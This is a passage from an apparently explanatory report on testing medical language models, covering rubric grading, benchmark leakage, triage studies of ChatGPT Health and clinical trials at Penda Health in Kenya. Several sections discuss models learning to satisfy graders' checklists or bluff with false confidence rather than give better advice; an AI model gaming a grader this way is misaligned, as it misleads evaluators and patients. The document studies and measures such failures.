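| States the dose firmly | +5 | −15 |
| States the dose, says it may be wrong and tells the user to check with a pharmacist | +3 | −3 |

Saying "I don't know the maximum dose, so ask a pharmacist" scores 0, and ignoring the question scores −1. Under this scoring, the model does best by stating the dose firmly when it is more than 86% sure, hedging between 50% and 86%, and admitting that it doesn't know below 50%. If it hedged everything, it would lose points on the doses it knows well. The grader should count a hedge only if it concerns the dose itself. Otherwise, a general disclaimer at the end would reduce the penalty for every wrong guess in the answer.

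When physicians disagree about the right advice, the rubric should score the model's description of the uncertainty separately from its recommendation. *AcuityBench* (2026), a test of how well models judge urgency, had a physician review GPT-5.4's answers to 20 highly ambiguous cases. The physician agreed with the model's choice of urgency in only 10, but rated its description of the uncertainty at least 4 out of 5 in all 20. A rubric that scored only the choice would have failed half the answers. Those failures would mostly have reflected differences of opinion, since the same physician agreed with the expert panel's middle verdict in just 6 cases. One physician's ratings are limited evidence, but they suggest that a model can describe a difficult decision well even when doctors would decide it differently.

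*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) also separates these judgments. The rubric scores uncertainty from 1 to 5, with lower scores for both false certainty and generic hedging, and scores completeness separately. A more complete answer therefore can't offset unjustified confidence unless the developer adds the scores together. The researchers haven't yet tested whether different physicians would give the same scores.

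A developer can check whether its rubrics encourage bluffing by measuring ECE and AUROC before and after training, on questions unlike those used in training. Calibration can improve on the training task while getting worse on others. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, rewarding correctness alone lowered the calibration error on the training task from 53 points to 37, but raised it on the other tests from 40 to 46.

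## Testing on questions the panel did not write

A model that scores higher after training on physicians' criteria may be giving better advice, or it may have learned what those particular physicians like to see. Testing it on more questions from the same physicians won't show which, so the developer also needs tests that differ from the training material in several ways, each of which can expose a different shortcut.

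### From held-out questions to independent teams

The table starts with the test closest to training and ends with the most distant.

| Test | Example, for a model trained on the question about blood in phlegm | Shortcut it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out questions by the same physicians | A question about blood in urine | Memorising particular questions |
| New physicians | A similar question, with criteria by physicians who took no part in training | Learning one panel's preferences |
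| New languages and specialties | A question in Amharic, or one about a rash | Learning advice that only fits familiar subjects |
| Altered wording | "I keep spitting up red stuff, is that bad?" | Reacting to familiar phrases |
| New task formats | Summarising a hospital letter, or choosing how soon someone needs care | Learning the layout that rubrics reward |
| Independent teams | A test by people with no stake in the result | Choices by the developer that favour its own model |

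An outside team usually brings its own physicians, wording and format, so a model is least likely to pass its test just by repeating patterns learned from the panel's questions. But if the model fails, the developer can't tell which difference caused the failure. Tests that change fewer things can help narrow it down. If the model does well on questions from new physicians but poorly on reworded questions, the wording is the likely cause.

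Tests in new languages are easy to design badly. For example, according to *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025), MMedBench covers six languages but consists of multiple-choice questions. It therefore can't measure whether a patient would understand a free-text answer in any of those languages.

Much of the evidence on training with rubrics comes from the first row of the table, where researchers train a model on part of HealthBench and test it on another part, often the Hard subset. The Hard conversations belong to the full set, so researchers must first remove them from the training questions. Even then, the two parts draw on the same pool of physicians and use the same themes and style of criterion, so a model that has learned to end every answer with a list of warning signs will gain points on both. The Hard conversations are difficult for models, but they can still closely resemble the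 training questions.

A developer with its own panel can run tests further down the table with little extra work by holding out everything that certain physicians wrote, or every question in certain languages, instead of holding out questions at random.

### How test questions leak into training

Developers can expose a model to test material without intending to cheat. Once a test is public, people copy its questions into web pages, papers and code repositories, which developers then collect for pretraining. A developer may also buy practice questions that a supplier adapted from the test, or train its model on answers from another model already trained on the test questions.

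A developer that uses a test to choose between versions of a model can overestimate the chosen version's accuracy, even if no version was trained on the test questions. Suppose a developer trains 20 equally good versions, and each version's score has a standard error of 1 point. The best score will be about 1.9 points too high on average, because the developer picked the luckiest version. The developer therefore needs a different test for the final measurement.

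To guard against leakage, Wu and colleagues published 30% of the cases in the NOHARM benchmark and kept 70% private. To see what leakage would look like, they put the public cases and the experts' recommendations into Gemini 3.5 Flash's instructions, and fine-tuned Google's small MedGemma 1.5 model on 330 public examples. Both models then scored almost perfectly on the public cases and clearly worse on the private ones. None of the models in the main evaluation showed this pattern.

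This check detects a model that has memorised the public answers. It would miss a model trained on thousands of new questions in the style of NOHARM, since that model would improve on both the public and private cases. The check also requires the private cases to stay private, but every company whose model is tested receives the questions. Wu and colleagues asked the makers of specialised clinical tools for access that kept no record of the questions.

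Another approach is to keep replacing the questions. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) introduced MedEvalArena, a benchmark that can be regenerated, and used it to test six leading models. New questions can't have leaked, but a new set may be easier or harder than the last, so both versions of a model should answer the same set.

### Measuring how much carries over

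A developer that wants to find out what its physicians contributed should choose and record the tests, the grader and the model settings before training. Otherwise it will be tempted to report whichever tests went well. Even if training has no effect, ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, have about a 40% chance of showing at least one apparent change.

The developer then trains two versions of the model that differ only in whether their training includes the physicians' data. The version without it should get the same amount of training on other material. Otherwise, the measured effect of the physicians' data will include the effect of extra training. Training each version several times would show how much the results vary by chance.

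The margin of error depends on the number of separate cases. NOHARM has 1,100 tasks, but these are 100 cases that each appear in an original form and ten variants. A model that misses a diagnosis in one form will probably miss it in the others. The usual correction is:

effective number of tasks = total tasks / (1 + (tasks per case − 1) × correlation)

Wu and colleagues found correlations of 0.5 to 0.85 between results on the same case. The 1,100 tasks therefore provide only about as much information as 116 to 183 independent ones, and an analysis that ignored this would understate the margin of error by a factor of two to three.

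Resampling by case avoids the problem. The software draws 100 cases at random from the original 100, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each drawn case includes all its variants and both models' answers. The software calculates the gain, then repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of these gains gives the margin of error. Wu and colleagues used 10,000 repetitions for their model scores and drew the cases separately within each specialty.

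The developer can now compare the gains:

carry-over = gain on the outside test / gain on the panel's test

If training on the physicians' data raises a model's score by 12 points on the panel's test and by 3 points on a test the panel did not write, a quarter of the gain carried over. If the 3-point gain has a margin of error of 2 points either way, the true share could be anywhere from 8% to 42%, even if the 12-point gain is exact.

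The calculation also assumes that a point represents the same improvement on both tests, which is often untrue. Fan and Yoon report that their training method beat ordinary rubric training by about 2.5 to 3.2 points on HealthBench Hard and by 6 to 20 points on PubMedQA, a test of understanding research abstracts. The larger gain on PubMedQA is not good evidence that the method helps several times more with reading abstracts than with answering patients.

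One remedy is to measure each gain as a share of the gap between the model's starting score and the score of a strong reference, such as answers that specialists have agreed on. Suppose the model rose from 50 to 62 on the panel's test, where the reference answers score 74, and from 70 to 73 on the outside test, where they score 80. It closed half of the gap on the first test and 30% on the second, so the carry-over is 60%, compared with 25% when the gains are measured in raw points. Neither figure is the correct one, so a developer should publish the four scores to let readers see how much the carry-over depends on the scale.

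The carry-over ratio is also unstable when the gain on the panel's test is small. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, physicians' edits to draft rubrics raised scores by 4.1 points on HealthBench and 6.9 points on a separate test of medical reasoning, but lowered them by 3.6 points on a safety test. The carry-over is 168% on the reasoning test and minus 88% on the safety test, so the separate gains and losses are more informative.

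### OpenAI's comparison with physicians

In a June 2026 OpenAI comparison that didn't depend on a rubric, physicians preferred GPT-5.5 Instant's answers to other physicians' answers. The reviewers assessed 3,500 responses for accuracy, communication, completeness, following instructions and helpfulness with health decisions. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.5 Instant missed fewer warning signs and necessary referrals than the physicians or the older models did.

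This is better evidence than a higher HealthBench score, since a model that had merely learned to satisfy a checklist might have done worse.

But this evidence comes from OpenAI, which developed the model, selected the conversations and organised both groups of physicians. Its post doesn't give the number of conversations behind the 3,500 responses, which affects the margin of error. If each conversation had five responses, for example, there were only 700 conversations. The post also doesn't say whether the judges came from the network whose feedback had shaped the model, or whether they could guess which responses a model had written.

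The comparison also can't show what the physicians' data contributed, since the newer and older models differ in many other ways. OpenAI could make the result more convincing by having an outside group choose the conversations and the judges, and by publishing the answers.

### Changing the questions

Altering exam questions is a simple way to test whether a model recognises an answer or works it out. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA and replaced the right option with "None of the other answers". According to The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds*, a clinician then reviewed the altered questions and kept the 68 in which the new option was the only correct one.

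The six models were DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. All of them did worse on the altered questions. PCMED Project's *How Robust are Large Language Models in the Medical Setting?* reports that the smallest drop was 8.82%, equivalent to six questions out of 68. The largest was about 38%.

A model that reached the right diagnosis by reasoning should detect that the diagnosis is missing from the list, so the drop suggests some reliance on familiar answers. However, rejecting every option is harder than choosing the best one, and doctors might lose marks on it too. It is difficult to say how much of the drop is specific to models without giving doctors the same altered test.

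Those six models are now old. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on 17 models, the newest being GPT-5.2. It used difficult real cases from the medical journal JAMA and replaced the right answer with "None of the above", alongside three wrong diagnoses. GPT-4o correctly chose "None of the above" 30% of the time. GPT-5.2 did better, but still picked a wrong diagnosis in about half the cases.

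The wording of the safe option made a large difference. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" only 25% of the time, the rate expected from choosing at random among four options, and "I need assistance" only 20% of the time. If the model had ruled out all three diagnoses, it shouldn't have chosen one of them, even if "I don't know" was a poor description of its position.

Patients may offer a chatbot several guesses about their diagnosis, all of them wrong. Someone might ask, "I'm coughing up blood, is it bronchitis or pneumonia?" when the cause is a clot in the lung. A panel could include questions like this in its outside test and award points for questioning the user's guesses.

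NOHARM changes the details of a case while keeping the right advice the same. A language model suggested 20 changes to each case, such as an extra item in the medical history, and specialists picked ten that shouldn't affect the recommendations. Every model's performance declined on the altered versions. This decline is less likely to be a quirk of exam formats, because real medical records are full of irrelevant details.

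### Broader tests of medical work

A model that gives good advice to patients may be poor at other medical tasks, and training may have made it worse at them. In *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2025) distinguish between explaining what an MRI scan is, listing the drugs in a hospital letter, advising whether a patient needs a scan, and drafting the order for one. They argue that a developer needs evidence for the specific task it wants the model to do.

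*MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest attempt to cover this range. It divides medical work into 121 tasks in five categories: clinical decisions, patient communication, note-writing, research and administration. The first evaluation compared nine models: Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and its mini version, Llama 3.3 and o3-mini. DeepSeek R1 won 66% of its head-to-head comparisons with the others.

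On 5 February 2026, GPT-5 led MedHELM's public ranking with a win rate of 0.703, followed by o4-mini with 0.697, according to Good Judgment Open (2026). A win rate depends on the opponents, so a model's rate can fall when stronger models join the ranking, even if its answers stay the same. These figures therefore don't show how much better GPT-5 is than DeepSeek R1 was.

MedHELM's maintainers at Stanford choose which models to test, so a developer can't simply submit two versions of its model to measure the effect of its physicians' data. Some of the datasets are private because they belong to hospitals or companies. This protects them from leakage but also prevents outsiders from repeating the whole evaluation.

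Researchers at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, compared three more recent models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, with two tools for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. They used MedQA, HealthBench and 100 questions that physicians had asked in practice. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* describes the comparison. The HealthBench scores and the ratings on physicians' questions below come from Darwin Research Group.

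| Model | HealthBench score | Physicians' questions (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 62.6 | 3.24 |

GPT-5.2 led by almost 9 points on HealthBench, the test that its own developer had built, but there was no significant difference between the three general models on the physicians' questions. The four-point scale may have left too little room to separate them, since all three were close to the top. The gap between the general models and the clinical tools, however, appeared on all three tests. HealthBench seems to have been a good guide to large differences and a poor one to small differences. (The scores are far above those OpenAI reports for its own models, so the marking or the choice of questions must have differed.)

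2 Minute Medicine summarises a study in which models worked through medical cases in stages. When asked early on to list the possible diagnoses, every model failed more than 80% of the time. The researchers counted any answer that wasn't fully correct as a failure, which is a strict standard for a list. But a developer that tested its model only on final diagnoses would miss this weakness.

### NOHARM's estimate of severe harm

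NOHARM uses different physicians, questions and marking methods, and no developer ran it. Its 100 cases come from 4,356 requests that Stanford doctors sent to specialists in 2023 and 2024. Reviewers chose 149 candidates, then kept ten in each of ten specialties, including dermatology and kidney disease. They also altered personal details to protect patients' identities.

The marking scheme is meant to cover whatever a model might recommend. Eight language models proposed good and bad actions for each case, 17,278 in all, which a physician condensed to 4,249. Three physicians from the panel of 29 then rated each action from 1 to 9, where 9 means that leaving the action out could cause severe harm and 1 means that taking it could. Wu and colleagues counted an error as severe only if all three physicians had rated it so. A language model matched each AI system's advice to the list of actions,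 and it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another (kappa 0.80 versus 0.78).

The severe-harm rates ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% of cases across 20 language models and four clinical tools. The clinical tools, which search medical sources before answering, had the lowest rates, so the 2.9% most likely belongs to one of them. The range also includes older models, which the team tested to track progress, so 24.6% is not necessarily typical of current ones.

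Strict marking may partly explain why more than 80% of severe errors were omissions. The grader often counted an action as missing if the answer implied it without stating it. General models also did better when their instructions asked for a complete answer, which suggests that they sometimes left out actions they could have recommended. But those omissions are just as unhelpful to a patient as ones caused by a lack of knowledge. The ranking of models also hardly changed when the team penalised long answers, and the conclusions changed little when it left out whole categories of action, such as counselling.

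NOHARM and the NYU Langone study reached different conclusions about whether specialised tools are better than general models. This may be because NOHARM uses long, unusual cases that a family doctor couldn't settle alone, where a literature search should help most. The two teams may also have used different tools, or the same ones at different times. Wu and colleagues found that clinical products did worse when people typed the questions in by hand than when software sent them directly. Since two careful outside tests can give opposite results, a developer shouldn't treat either as conclusive.

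The cases are also a limited test of advice to the public. Doctors wrote them, and specialists had to agree on the right recommendations before a case could enter the test, so questions that divide experts are missing. The specialists added missing facts or adjusted the recommendations in 61% of cases. For questions from patients, *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study by Draelos and colleagues in which 5% to 13% of answers to 222 questions were unsafe, depending on the model. That study tested GPT-4o and Llama 3, among others, and its standard for "unsafe" differs from NOHARM's, so its rates can't be compared with NOHARM's.

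### ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

The best-known outside test of a health chatbot is *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature Medicine that February. The researchers tested OpenAI's health product within days of its launch. They wrote 30 scenarios covering 21 areas of medicine, each in two versions, for a total of 60 written cases, or vignettes. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added measurements such as blood results.

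The team ran each vignette under 16 conditions, varying the patient's race and gender, whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. This produced 960 responses. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters: A for staying at home, B for seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C for seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and D for going to the emergency room now.

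The headline result was that it under-triaged 52% of emergencies, or 33 of 64 responses. Those responses covered only two emergencies: an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people with diabetes. After reviewers questioned this, the team added four classic emergencies.

| Emergency | Version | Under-triaged responses |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | With measurements | 13 of 16 |
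| Asthma attack | Symptoms and history only | 15 of 16 |
| DKA | With measurements | 5 of 16 |
| DKA | Symptoms and history only | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis, aortic dissection | Both | 0 of 128 |

The 52% figure supports few conclusions because it combines only two cases, asthma at 87.5% and DKA at 15.6%. Resampling these two cases with replacement gives 87.5%, 52% or 15.6%, depending on the draw. Including the four classic emergencies would lower the overall rate to 17%. However, the team tested those more than two weeks later, possibly on an updated model, and a chatbot is least likely to miss that kind of emergency.

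The errors came from a small number of cases, but they could harm patients. In the DKA responses, ChatGPT Health identified "early or mild" DKA from the blood results but still told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, although guidelines treat DKA as an emergency. In the asthma case, it treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as a reassuring sign. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that it identifies emergencies with obvious signs but fails when the danger lies in how the illness is developing.

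For cases that people could safely monitor at home, ChatGPT Health made the opposite mistake, recommending more care than necessary in 65% of responses, and in 95% when it had no measurements. A developer that responded to the headline by making the model more cautious would increase these unnecessary recommendations.

The model's stated confidence averaged 79% when its answers were right and 76% when they were wrong, so it was little help in finding errors. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports a similar problem in another specialty. The chatbots under-triaged 23 psychiatric emergencies and gave a high confidence rating every time.

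ChatGPT Health can show a banner with the number of a suicide helpline, and its failure to do so reliably may be the most worrying result. After starting with a single scenario, the team tested seven involving suicidal thoughts, each in two versions, and the banner appeared in only 4 of the 14 vignettes. It appeared less reliably for people who had thought of a method than for one who hadn't. The banner is a product feature separate from the model's written answer, so better training of the model might not fix the problem, which is a good reason to test the finished product as well as the model.

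### What the reviewers and OpenAI objected to

Nature Medicine published the reviewers' reports. One reviewer pointed out that the 16 conditions hardly changed the responses, so the study hadn't really tested the model 960 times. Reviewers also doubted that patients would write like the vignettes, and objected that making the model pick a letter kept it from hedging or explaining. One added that people in a real emergency are more likely to call an ambulance than to open a chatbot.

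Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that the vignettes gave the model complete, well-organised information, so it was unlikely to do better with what real patients write. They accepted that the forced choice was a limitation and described the study as a stress test. They also noted that the product doesn't turn emergencies away, and that OpenAI's own HealthBench includes emergency referrals.

In a related objection, an OpenAI spokesperson told Medical Economics that the study didn't reflect how people normally use ChatGPT Health, which is meant for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. The spokesperson added that the product was available to only a limited number of users while the company worked on safety. OpenAI had also said at launch that ChatGPT Health isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment (Healthcare Brew, 2026). The point about follow-up questions is fair, but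 the disclaimer is less persuasive because someone who asks whether to go to hospital will act on the answer whatever the product's stated purpose.

### Repeating the test with free-form answers

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, checked how much the format mattered. They gave the original 60 vignettes, without the added conditions, to six models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and Gemini 3 Flash and 3.1 Pro. They also rewrote each vignette in a patient's words, and a physician checked that the facts and the urgency hadn't changed. When models answered in free text, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both also among the models tested, each converted the advice into a letter.

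| Format | Right level of care, all 60 vignettes (%) | Under-triage, asthma and DKA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, with a letter | 81.8 | 16.7 |
| Original wording, free answer | 80.6 | 35.4 |
| Patient's wording, free answer | 78.7 | 50.0 |
| Patient's wording, one letter only | 84.4 | 20.8 |

On these emergencies, the model scored worse with free answers than with forced letters, the opposite of what the reviewers had suspected. But every free answer counted as under-triage had received a C, and many of them told the patient to be seen the same day and to go to the emergency room if a test was abnormal or the symptoms returned. The four-letter scale has no option for "today", so the graders had to choose between "now" and "within 24 to 48 hours" (C).

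Whether that advice is safe depends on the reader. A person with diabetes who owns a meter can follow "check your ketones now, and go to the emergency room if they are high", but someone who stops reading at "get seen today" might wait until the evening. A physician on the team rated 20 of 23 sampled answers as safe and disagreed that the emergency room was the only reasonable choice for the asthma patient. This is one physician's opinion on a small sample, but it shows that part of the original failure rate depends on a disputed label.

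An earlier experiment by the same team found the opposite effect of answer format. It used a different description of an asthma attack. Three of the five models chose the multiple-choice option for emergency care in 0% to 24% of attempts, but recommended emergency care every time in free text. Fraile Navarro and colleagues first concluded that models do better in natural conversation, then withdrew that general claim after the larger test. Because either format can produce better answers, developers should test both and publish both results.

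The replication doesn't rule out problems with ChatGPT Health, because the team couldn't use the product in Australia and the original study's log lists a small model, GPT-5-mini, behind it. On the same 60 vignettes without the added conditions, ChatGPT Health chose an acceptable level of care 80.0% of the time, close to the six models' 81.8%, and under-triaged one of the four emergency vignettes. Its overall accuracy appears ordinary, but its performance on emergencies remains uncertain because the study contained so few.

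Both teams also ended each test after the model's first reply. Of the free-text answers, 60% made the advice conditional on something the model didn't know, and 37% asked the patient a question, which went unanswered. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose writing the patient's answers in advance, so that every model can ask questions and gets the same facts if it does. For the question about blood in phlegm, the scripted answers might include that the person takes warfarin, a blood thinner, which a model would learn only if it asked.

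## Testing with real users and after release

A scripted patient mentions warfarin as soon as the model asks about blood thinners, but a real person may not know that warfarin is a blood thinner, or may stop reading before the question.

People can also get a good answer and still make a bad decision. Someone who reads "see a doctor soon" may book an appointment for next week when they need one today. Someone who hopes for good news about bloody phlegm might also steer the model towards bronchitis by asking "It's just bronchitis, isn't it?" HealthBench, NOHARM and the ChatGPT Health triage study all score the model's text, so they can't detect these failures. To find them, researchers have to let people use the model and record what they decide.

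### The Oxford trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Nature Medicine, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested LLMs as medical assistants with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions such as gallstones, pneumonia and a clot in the lung, and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions worth considering for each scenario. Participants imagined that a scenario was happening to them at home, chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice.

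The team randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each used a chatbot running GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, a model that searches the internet before it answers. The control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Names a relevant condition, alone (%) | Names one when talking to a person (%) | Right level of care, alone (%) |
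|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7 | 65.7 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2 | 67.0 | 48.8 |
| Command R+ | 90.8 | 73.2 | 55.5 |

People using these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of responses and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did about as well on the level of care but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

The drop from about 95% to 34.5% probably exaggerates the problem. A response counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, which favours long lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The level of care has a single right answer, so the drop on that measure, from an average of 56.3% to at most 44.2%, better shows how much accuracy was lost between model and user.

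Some of the loss happened before the model gave its advice. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, and in 16 the person's first message left out part of the relevant information. Only seven of those 16 mentioned further symptoms later. Two people given the same scenario, bleeding around the brain, told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one added that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o advised that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Several people mainly asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause.

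The rest of the loss occurred after the models gave their advice, when participants chose among the suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions that participants went on to name, 38.7% were on the list, so people were only slightly better than chance at picking out the good suggestions. One participant explained their choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

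User satisfaction didn't reflect how well people made decisions. People who had used GPT-4o made no better decisions than the control group, but they were more likely to recommend chatbots for medical questions.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without real participants would have predicted the results. They had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 simulated conversations. The simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, much more often than the real participants did. They were also too consistent: in 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten attempts were right or all ten were wrong. Scores with simulated patients only weakly predicted real people's choice of care and didn't predict the conditions they named. Exam questions on the same conditions didn't predict the results any better. A newer model might play a more realistic patient, but a developer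 would first have to compare it with real people.

The trial's participants weren't ill, and each earned £2.25. A person in pain knows more about the symptoms than a script can convey and has more reason to read carefully, but may also be too frightened to do so. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, so all three models are now old. Physicians found that GPT-5.5 Instant asks for needed context more often than older models do, which might prevent some of the early losses but wouldn't necessarily help people choose among the model's suggestions.

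### A later trial with a newer model

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on people who said they wanted to prepare for a real medical appointment. The Google team compared a chatbot given minimal instructions to versions that led the person step by step through giving some background, learning what to expect, and choosing questions for the doctor. The analysis covered 802 adults in the United States and 866 conversations between November 2025 and May 2026.

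After the conversation, 73.8% of people who used the structured versions felt prepared, compared with 57.0% of those who used the plain version. Clinicians who didn't know the study's design rated the preparation as comprehensive in 67.2% of completed sessions with the structured versions and 50.6% with the plain one. Both groups used the same model, so the improvement came from the instructions alone.

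But every participant used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether chatbots are better than a search engine. It also didn't test whether people chose the right level of care, and only about half of the conversations led to a completed survey. The clinicians' ratings didn't correlate significantly with the participants' ratings of the same sessions, so a developer that collects only one kind will miss whatever the other measures.

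A developer could repeat the Oxford trial with two versions of its model, one trained on its physicians' data and one not, plus a group that uses a search engine. It would need about 1,100 responses per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct decisions from 44% to 50%, and more if the trial used only ten scenarios. The trial would cost far less than a large panel of physicians, and it would measure users' decisions, which the panel's work is supposed to improve.

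### AI as a second reader in Kenyan clinics

Trained clinicians might make better use of a model's advice than the public does. Wu and colleagues studied this with 101 physicians and written cases, and Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, tried it in real visits.

Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the officer's notes during the visit, but the officer makes every decision. A green tick means no concerns, a yellow bell marks optional advice, and a red alert marks advice the officer must read before continuing.

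*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 57 officers who had the tool with 49 who didn't, at 15 clinics. Penda had assigned the officers at random within each clinic. The paper gives a total of 39,849 visits, though the two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know about the tool, looked for errors in the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits.

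| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult (%) | Visits needed to prevent one error |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 31.8 | 11.3 |
| Tests ordered | 10.3 | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0 | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 12.7 | 13.9 |

Together, the two columns imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. The physicians still found a treatment error in nearly half of the visits with the tool.

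The reviewers judged visits from the notes alone, and by the end of the study officers with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters compared with 490 for those without it. Some of the fall in history-taking errors may therefore come from officers writing down questions they would have asked anyway. Longer notes are less likely to explain the better prescriptions. The physicians agreed only modestly about which visits contained errors, with kappas of 0.22 to 0.29. The fall in treatment errors was larger when GPT-4.1 rated the notes, at 21.5% compared with 12.7% when physicians did. Korom and colleagues suggest that the officers may have learned to write notes that a language model rates highly.

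Patients didn't report a clear benefit. In a follow-up call eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of patients answered the call. Their answers may also be a poor measure of the quality of care. Patients who had received inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate medicine (12.3%), perhaps because they had expected a prescription.

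OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physician reviewers, and several of the paper's authors work there.

### How clinicians shaped the tool

An earlier version of AI Consult worked only when an officer clicked a button, and officers used it in about 60% of visits. Penda made the next version run automatically. Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had usually explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. The tool now checks each section of the notes as soon as the officer moves on from it.

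Testing with officers also changed the alerts. Early versions raised a red alert whenever part of the patient's history was missing. The requests were reasonable, but meeting them all would have changed how officers work too drastically, so Penda relaxed that rule but kept the red alert for missing vital signs. Officers also waited in case an alert was still coming, and the green tick solved this. The software had also become so slow under heavy use that its advice often came too late, which Penda discovered only by watching officers at work.

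These changes didn't retrain GPT-4o. Penda's staff wrote the instructions and examples, and its engineers changed when and how the advice appeared.

Penda also measured whether officers acted on the advice, using the share of visits in which the last check was still red. For officers without the tool, the software ran the checks but didn't show the results. At first the share was 35% to 40% in both groups. After Penda made the tool more reliable, appointed colleagues as coaches and showed officers their own figures, it fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other group. The reduction in treatment errors was also larger in this period, at 12.7% compared with 4.3% in the first month.

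### The randomised follow-up

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a larger test of patient outcomes at Penda's 16 clinics from April to July 2025. The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, which still ran on GPT-4o. Experts then judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

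Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a margin of error from 45% lower to 8% higher. The AI group did slightly worse in the raw results but better after adjustment, probably because the split of patients between the groups varied by clinic. At one clinic, officers with AI saw 1,088 patients and the others saw 401, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585.

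The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. This is consistent with a small benefit over two weeks but rules out a large one. Reviewers again found better diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group's notes. Better decisions may have little effect on outcomes within two weeks if most patients recover anyway.

A panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated 91.8% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and ignored it in 23.2%. The panel judged that the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice was justified in just 28.4% of cases. The trial found no serious harm linked to the tool, but detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

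The two Kenyan studies show that AI can improve the care clinicians record, in clinics that put a lot of work into fitting it into their routine. They provide little evidence about chatbots that advise patients directly, where no clinician checks the advice before the patient acts on it.

### OpenAI's 71% figure

Trials take months, and developers may replace a model before the results appear, so they also monitor the answers that users receive. In June 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of health responses with at least one flagged factuality issue had fallen by 71% in two months. Its post doesn't give the starting rate, the monitor's accuracy or a separate count of omissions, and it gives only a partial record of other changes in the traffic. A reader would need all of this information to judge the figure.

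The same percentage can describe very different situations.

| Flagged before (%) | Flagged after (%) | Relative fall (%) | Still flagged, per billion answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 71 | 20 million |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 71 | 2 million |

The monitor still flags one answer in 50 in the first case and one in 500 in the second. A user deciding how far to trust an answer needs to know which case is closer to the truth.

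Flags also aren't the same as errors:

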